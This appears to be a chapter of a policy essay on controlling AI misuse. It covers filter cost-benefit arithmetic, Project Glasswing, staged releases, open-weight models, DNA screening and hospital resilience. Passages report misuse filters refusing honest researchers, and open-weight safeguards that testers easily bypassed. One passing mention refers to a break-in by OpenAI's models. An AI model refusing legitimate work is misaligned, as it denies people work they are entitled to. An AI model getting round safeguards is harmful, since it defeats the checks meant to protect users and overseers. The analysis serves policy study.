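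In their text, Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio as the inverse of the equation, with the loss of legitimate use as the numerator. The equation is the version that fits their argument, in which a higher ratio favours the restriction.

Suppose people make a million legitimate uses of a model, worth $10 each, and 1,000 misuses that cost $5,000 each. The legitimate uses are worth $10 million and the misuses cost $5 million, so the Value Ratio is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. The company considers a filter that stops 80 percent of misuse and 2 percent of legitimate use. If stopping a request removes all of its benefit or harm, the Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 2 = 40, and the filter scores 0.5 × 40 = 20. It prevents $4 million of harm, which is 20 times the $200,000 of legitimate use it blocks.

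A total ban stops everything, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. It prevents $5 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, so its score is 0.5. A score below 1 means that doing nothing would be better.

But the restriction with the highest score is not always the best one, because the score measures harm prevented per dollar of use lost and not the total gain. The difference becomes important as misuse gets more harmful:

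| Restriction | Net benefit if a misuse costs $5,000 | Net benefit if a misuse costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that stops 80% of misuse and 2% of use | $3.8 million | $47.8 million |
| Ban that stops all misuse and all use | −$5 million | $50 million |
| Ban that stops 80% of misuse and all use | −$6 million | $38 million |

The filter lets 200 misuses through. A perfect ban stops those too, but it eliminates the remaining 98 percent of legitimate use, worth $9.8 million. The ban is therefore better if the 200 misuses cost more than $9.8 million, or $49,000 each. At $60,000 per misuse, the ban does more good, even though the filter still has the higher score, 240 against 6.

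A ban that stops only 80 percent of misuse never does better than the filter, however harmful misuse becomes, because it prevents the same harm while depriving honest users of far more benefit. Real bans are likely to miss some misuse in this way, since criminals can steal a model or get one abroad while law-abiding firms lose access. Anyone who prefers a ban to access controls therefore has to argue both that the ban would stop noticeably more misuse and that each misuse is very harmful.

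The example also treats every misuse as equally harmful, when a real model might attract thousands of petty frauds and one attempt to start an epidemic. A company can deal with this by using a strict filter for a few biological questions and a loose one for emails. Nobody has good figures for either, and Anderljung and Hazell ask for research to estimate them. They cite discouraging early evidence on classifiers from an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent. That is a ratio of less than 3, compared with 40 in the example. The tool dates from early 2023 and was not designed to detect misuse, so it is weak evidence about filters today.

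Restrictions can also make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell mention an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it. Few people would prefer email without those filters, even though they sometimes block genuine messages.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely. Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give defenders these capabilities first.

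Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

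In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, a sensible condition because an intruder in a partner's network might be able to use the model too.

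This design gives a lot of protection for each organisation it admits, since fixing one widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteers to need the most advanced tools. The company said it could not open the model to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough.

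Anthropic has since developed a version for the public, Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos is for cybersecurity teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. By default, they must let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic therefore does not have to apply the same restrictions to everyone. The hospital's security firm can apply for Mythos, while its accountants can use Fable without noticing much difference.

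### GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's pause

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in stages because the US government asked it to. Earlier in June 2026, President Trump had signed an order for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before wider release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary too, though the government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

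The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, and that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing that it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and partners abroad. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

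The thirteen-day preview is better evidence for staged release as a way to test safeguards than as a way to give defenders a head start. Thirteen days may be enough to find faults in a filter, but most hospitals could not repair their networks in that time, and very few had access. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest customers could still do their work. It had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for weaknesses in the safeguards, and it hired outside experts to look for more.

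In his essay of November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause restricts only who can use a model that already exists. Anthropic also restricted development by separately delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

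The worked example helps explain why a company would withhold a more capable model even though its filters work as well as before. Each misuse of a more capable model may do more damage, and 200 misuses still get through the filter. If each one costs more than $49,000, withholding the model is better than releasing it with the filter. If the company first improves the filter to stop 95 percent of misuse, only 50 get through, and releasing the model is better until each misuse costs $196,000. Waiting for better filters can therefore make sense even for a company that thinks a permanent ban would be foolish.

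The pause is also voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it decides its classifiers are good enough. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the essay. Holding back products then is costly, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously, but investors will also want it to start selling again.

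### Refusing honest users

Even an accurate filter mostly stops honest people, because they far outnumber those who misuse the system. In the worked example, it blocks 800 misuses and 20,000 legitimate uses, so about 96 percent of blocked requests are innocent. The filter is still worth having on those numbers, but the people it refuses may disagree, and some of their work may be worth far more than $10. For example, if the filter stops a security researcher from testing a serious flaw, a hospital may remain exposed to attack.

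OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might occasionally block or delay legitimate work, especially where attack and defence look similar at first, but its announcement gives no rate. Anthropic has published one indirect measure. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is small, but the test covered science generally, and a virologist or a security tester would probably trigger the safeguards much more often.

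Verification programmes, the obvious remedy, work well for people with an employer to vouch for them, but a student, a freelance tester or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software will find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy. Excluding academics causes a further problem because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, society needs them to examine what powerful models can do and where they fail.

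Some organisations, such as hospitals with patient records, will also hesitate to let an AI company store their data. Anthropic is developing a system that would run the monitoring on data kept in the customer's own infrastructure. If it works, it would remove much of this objection for large customers, though a small clinic may have nobody to run it.

### Who decides whom to trust

Access controls give a lot of power to unelected decision-makers at the companies that run AI models. *Structured access* discusses the objection that the approach centralises power. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can now alter global security faster than states can design rules, and that their release decisions can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

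The companies also have commercial interests. Amazon and Google, for example, were launch partners in Project Glasswing and are large investors in Anthropic. They had a good claim to early access because many people depend on their software. Still, a rival cloud company that had to wait could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had applied the same standard to everyone.

Letting the government choose the customers does not necessarily solve the problem. When officials approve customers one at a time, as they did for GPT-5.6, a company that has fallen out with the administration may worry that it will be refused. Legislators could treat AI companies more like banks, which choose their own customers but must follow laws on whom they may refuse and whom they must check. An AI company might have to publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let an outside body hear appeals.

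Anderljung and Hazell note, however, that controls on misuse often work best when outsiders don't know the details, just as speed cameras catch fewer people when drivers know where the cameras are. A company could publish who qualifies for access and keep its methods for detecting misuse secret, but then independent inspectors would have to check that those methods are fair.

### When anyone can download an equal model

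A company can control access only to its own model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of the companies publishes its model's weights, an extortionist no longer needs an account with Anthropic or OpenAI to use a model that capable.

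In the worked example, the filter prevents $4 million of harm only if the people it blocks give up. If 95 percent of them carry out the same misuse with an open-weight model, the filter prevents $200,000 of harm, which is no more than the value of the legitimate use it blocks. Honest users can also switch, which would reduce the loss of legitimate use, but the filter would then make little difference to anyone.

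Companies may still be right to control access for a while. If a Glasswing partner uses its early access to repair a flaw in March, an attacker who gets an equally capable model in September can no longer exploit that flaw. The delay helps less against dangers that nobody can fix in advance, such as a virus that no existing vaccine works against. Many criminals will also keep using the big companies' services because they are convenient, and the companies' logs can expose them.

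A government that wanted the controls to last would have to restrict what developers may release, so that no other developer could publish an equally capable model. Defining which models the rule covers would be difficult, as it was in SB 1047, and the law would not bind developers in other countries.

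## The case for strengthening society's defences

A hospital that keeps its backups offline can restore its records after a ransomware attack, whichever AI model the attacker used and wherever that model was developed. Controls on developers and customers, however, work only on the models they cover. Some people therefore favour putting most of the effort into preparing the likely victims.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects their conclusion that governments must keep advanced models away from malicious people indefinitely.

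### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

Toner's argument rests on two trends in the cost of training. The world's best model costs more to train each year, but once a company has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

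That is one company's figure for one model, but if costs kept falling tenfold every two years, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. A regulator could at first inspect a handful of companies, but eight years later it would have to watch everyone with $100,000 to spend on computing.

Toner therefore distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government has a frontier target if it cares about the most advanced models, whatever they can do, and a fixed-capability target if it wants to keep a particular ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Controls on the frontier can last, because training the best model will continue to take enormous resources. Export controls, for example, can limit who assembles hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't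 stop someone from assembling eight in a basement.

Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability rather than the best model available. An extortionist, for example, needs a model just good enough to break into a hospital's computer systems. SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost would have covered the first model with that ability but exempted an equivalent model that was cheap to train a few years later.

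Toner illustrates the difference by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the level of enrichment, kept falling. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology didn't develop this way, but Toner thinks AI does, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

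### The adaptation buffer

Many supporters of open-weight models end their argument once they have concluded that controls would be draconian and futile. Toner objects that the danger remains. She proposes preparing for attacks during the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, which she calls the adaptation buffer.

Mythos Preview suggests how long a buffer might last. In June 2026, Anthropic expected other companies to match it within 6 to 12 months. If they do, the buffer will end between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after the April announcement.

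Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay wide availability, and she favours companies keeping their newest models private for a while. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Suppose a dangerous ability will appear in January 2028 and spread widely by January 2029, leaving 12 months to prepare. If companies delay open release by six months and trials give a year's warning before the ability appears, defenders have 30 months. The warning takes no tools away from honest users, but it is useless unless someone acts on it before any damage occurs.

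In that time, governments could help the operators of power and water systems rework their security and encourage software companies to build the newest AI into defensive products. They could also stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks and pay for vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

Some people reply that governments should still focus on the frontier, because defenders can always use a better model than attackers have. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But defenders have to install the better model before it can help them, and a hospital whose software is ten years old gets little protection from an AI company's latest release.

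Toner also acknowledges that her approach could fail. If AI progress is very fast, several new threats may arrive together, and the buffers may be too short to deal with any of them. Researchers might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She doesn't apply the argument to AI systems taking control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but not to machines more capable than themselves.

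Her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She finds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want much the same thing she does, a delay of a year or two so that defenders can catch up.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible defences using a framework that, like the Misuse Chain, follows harm from a capability to its effects. They call measures that leave the capability and its spread unchanged "adaptation", and divide them into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

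One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid such attacks, states could agree to track and prosecute the people responsible across borders. To defend against them, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and warn each other about intrusions. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid and compensation that spreads the losses.

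The threat of punishment counts as avoidance here, so people who would rely on the criminal law already support part of the programme. Many of the remedies are useful even if the AI threat turns out to be smaller than expected. For example, a backup generator keeps a hospital running after a storm as well as after a cyberattack.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, selects a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They call the ability to keep doing this resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, 2025) proposes measuring how vulnerable and resilient a country is, which would help with identifying risks. But knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick response. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

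### The dispute over "extraordinary" measures

Whether society has time to adapt depends partly on how unusual a technology AI is. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, admires that essay and thinks much of the economic evidence fits it. When he wrote in May, American unemployment was under 5 percent, and employment and wages had risen even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

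Thompson then asks what would follow if the essay were wrong. AI that writes its own code might build a better model, which would then build a better one, and he cites an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that this process has a 60 percent chance of beginning by 2028. Earlier technologies such as cars could not improve themselves in this way. He also argues that AI can develop abilities that even its developers don't expect, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to its risks. He concludes that AI is abnormal and that governments must therefore stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

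The point about unexpected abilities is a problem for Toner as well. Forecasting can lengthen a buffer only if someone sees the ability coming.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They complain that Thompson never specifies the "extraordinary" rules he has in mind, and they give three marks of such rules:

1. They are precautionary, meaning that they restrict an activity because of harm that people expect and not harm that has occurred.
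2. They restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers instead of criminals.
3. They bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. The government's decision in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw two models appears to have had all three. A law like the SAFE AI Act would have only the first two, because Congress would have debated and passed it.

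Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had no other defences ready. The criticism is largely right even though the plan from Hendrycks and colleagues has three parts, because one equally capable open-weight model would get around them all.

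Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that resilience works comes from computer security. Programs called fuzzers test software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. They have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems under test. The early internet is less reassuring, because for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might have reduced the harm.

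Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies, local authorities and companies to work together for years, which the American federal government does badly. Blocking a model can take a single decision by the executive, and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk, which many people find satisfying. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will be forced into the extraordinary measures the two oppose. A legislator who expects that governments will never make that investment could reasonably take the warning as an argument for Thompson's side.

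In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to announce a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the institutions and habits that slow that transformation. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take AI's power seriously but ignore the institutions and habits. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and procedures do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, and call resilience the "most neglected" defence.

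Their emphasis on slow institutions complicates the case for resilience, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a criminal can start using a new model the day it appears. A hospital must first find the money, choose a product and train its staff, so the same kind of delay that protects jobs from AI also leaves hospitals exposed to it. Faster progress would make this worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and Toner herself doubts that adaptation would be enough in that situation.

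### What DNA screening would take

Laboratories often order custom synthetic DNA online. The companies that make it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks protect against misuse of any AI model, including models without safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 percent of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025.

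Nucleic acid screening is an old idea. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and that private groups developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding. A year later, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline.

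NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

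The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, so the defence will arrive about two years late. It will also be incomplete, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Biosecurity researchers told the journal Science about other gaps, as Wang (2026) reported in China Science Daily. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the exemption for shorter pieces of DNA, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy does not cover.

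Technology is also eroding the defence while governments are building it. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that runs a DNA security programme, reports that screening longer orders is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways to assemble genes from short pieces. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) add in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

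Joshua Monrad also wrote *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, an Institute for Progress roadmap that sets targets for 2030. Under these targets, more than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). The other 28 percent would let it through, so another target is to keep criminals from learning which suppliers those are. The remaining target is to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers.

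Funding is also uncertain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening programs, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". The cost may be lower than the benefits. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which supports compulsory screening, cites a British estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

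Only Congress can extend the duty to every supplier. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies give up little by signing, because the duties would fall on others. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year, so universal screening is unlikely to begin before 2028.

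DNA screening also does not fit neatly into the distinction that Kapoor and Narayanan draw. They recommend it as resilience, but it is precautionary, burdens honest researchers, currently rests on an executive order, and acts as a chokepoint. They might be better described as wanting governments to restrict the few physical things an attacker needs, which are easier to control than software, and to prepare for some attackers to succeed. Gronvall likewise calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

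### What hospital security would take

Attackers don't have to go through a supplier to reach a hospital's network, so each hospital has to defend itself. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. They want experts to attack these systems with AI to find weak points, and outsiders to be rewarded for reporting flaws. Someone then has to fix what the experts find, and people already find flaws faster than they fix them.

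If each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States needed two more security engineers at $200,000 a year each, the country would need 12,000 engineers, at a cost of $2.4 billion a year. The $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing equals about 4 percent of one year's cost, and the credits pay for the use of AI, not staff. Bernardi and colleagues note that two federal research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, have also invested in protecting infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant programme important but insufficient.

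Repairing shared software, as Project Glasswing's partners do, is cheaper. But each hospital still has to install the updates without interrupting care, and only the hospital can divide its network and test its backups. Congress could make such precautions a condition of Medicare payments, much as the DNA policy attaches conditions to research grants, although small rural hospitals would need help to comply.

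None of this could be finished by June 2027, the later end of Anthropic's estimate for when others will match Mythos Preview. But a hospital that cannot hire anyone by then can still keep an offline copy of its records and practise running its wards on paper for a week.

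## Can misuse be controlled once a capability has spread?

Hospitals and software companies need years to prepare their defences, and some attacks will come before they finish. How many of these attacks succeed depends partly on whether the authorities can control the people who misuse AI. Someone has to notice the misuse, trace it to a person and have legal power over that person, and this has to happen often enough to deter others.

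The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose investigators notice half of all attacks, identify the attacker in 40 percent of those, and can take half of those they identify to court. An attacker then has a 10 percent chance of being punished (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), the same as the extortionist in the earlier example. If investigators noticed every attack, the chance would rise to 20 percent, which would only just cancel the extortionist's expected gain.

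### What a company can see

An extortionist who attacks a hospital using a hosted service, meaning a model that a company runs on its own computers, leaves behind an account, payment details and a record of every request. The company may notice the attack before the hospital does. It can then close the account and give its records to the police.

AI companies publish threat reports on some of the misuse they find. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with the authorities. That October OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users who broke its rules, including scammers and government propagandists.

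Companies that host AI services can catch serious criminals, but their published reports don't show how many they miss. Each company also chooses which cases to publish, and has a commercial reason to choose the ones that make its monitoring look good. A better test would be to have outsiders imitate criminals without warning the monitoring team, and to publish how many of them the team caught. Real criminals might still hide better than the testers.

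Closing an account does not necessarily stop the person behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which is not many for a busy programmer, and closing any one of them would have achieved very little.

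A company may also notice something alarming and not report it to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account over conversations about gun violence. Its staff considered alerting the police but decided that the case did not meet their threshold. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It is unclear whether the chatbot contributed to the attack, so this may not count as misuse in the strict sense. But OpenAI had identified the account, and the authorities still had no chance to act. If companies told the police about every violent conversation, though, most of the users they reported would be novelists, worried relatives or people who will never hurt anyone.

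### When the weights are public

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders, and it had some evidence for this, since Hugging Face had used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards prevented leading American models from helping.

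Users can remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model, and even intact safeguards may offer little protection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several recent open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that their safeguards did little to impede the testing.

Crimes committed with a downloaded model can still be detected. A hospital hit by ransomware will notice that it cannot open its records, and the police can follow the ransom payment. Many people also run open-weight models on somebody else's computers. In November 2025 Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to an open-weight model through Hugging Face, which was technically able to log them even though the model's developer was not. Legislators could therefore ask hosting companies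 to keep records and watch for misuse, much as developers do for their own models. This would not cover criminals with enough hardware to run a model at home.

Governments have done little about this so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models does not yet appear to cover open ones. According to Axios, the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models.

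### How far open models trail

Controls on hosted models become much less effective when an equally capable open-weight model appears. Several organisations have estimated how long that takes, and their figures range from about three to ten months.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score, the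 gap grew to six months.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, on nine sets of problems in five fields. It estimated each model's ability from which problems the model solved and how hard they were. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only two months behind.

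This difference probably arises because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. CAISI used some problems that DeepSeek could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of problems, similarly found that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The longer estimates are therefore better evidence of what a criminal could do with an open model on an unfamiliar task.

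The lag may be shorter for hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short cybersecurity problems and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short problems, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so these results don't establish that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

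CAISI reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. It judged that the model matched the hacking skills of a closed model released four months earlier and the overall ability of one released six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since June.

If the best closed models are improving quickly, open models that lag by only a few months can still be much less capable. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its figures cannot be used to predict when open models will match them. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July, and found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Developers also keep some of their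 best models private, so comparisons of released models leave those out.

It is reasonable to plan for open models to match the newest capability after about six months, though ten would not be surprising. Until then, a criminal who wants that capability has to use a service that keeps records. After that, the largest open models still need rented servers, so the host may have records too. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Once criminals can run a model on their own computers, there may be no company with records of how they used it.

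### How fast the cost falls

A criminal who downloads a model pays only to run it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated this cost by multiplying the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model used to complete a test by the lowest price on the market. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the yearly fall at a factor of 9 to 900, depending on the task. That estimate used the price of individual tokens, which overstates the savings when newer models use more tokens to solve the same problem.

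Running AI models for an attack already costs little. AISI calculated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. An extortionist who stands to gain $10,000 from a hospital could afford an attempt with any of them.

Training an equally capable model also gets cheaper over time, so Toner doubts that anyone can contain a fixed capability for long. The table below shows how the cost of developing a capability would fall at three different rates, starting from $100 million, the minimum for SB 1047 to cover a model.

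| Cost falls each year by a factor of | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 million | $25 million | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 3 | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million | $15,000 |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $1 |

At the middle rate, a well-funded criminal group could afford the training after about four years, and an ordinary household might after eight. Newer estimates are closer to the bottom row. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the training compute used by models of similar ability released at different times. The median reduction was about tenfold a year, but individual comparisons ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable because it had so few models to compare.

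Other researchers disagree about as widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.
- A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is a judgement about the existing evidence and not a new measurement.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the highest estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the cheapest models to reach each level of ability, then averages the lines using subjective weights.

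In October 2026 Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, noted that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

The $1 in the table is unrealistic. A tenfold annual decline could not continue for eight years, because even a very efficient developer has to pay for data and electricity. The estimates cover only the computing a training run needs. They leave out engineers' salaries, which don't fall tenfold a year, and the falling price of chips, which would make training even cheaper.

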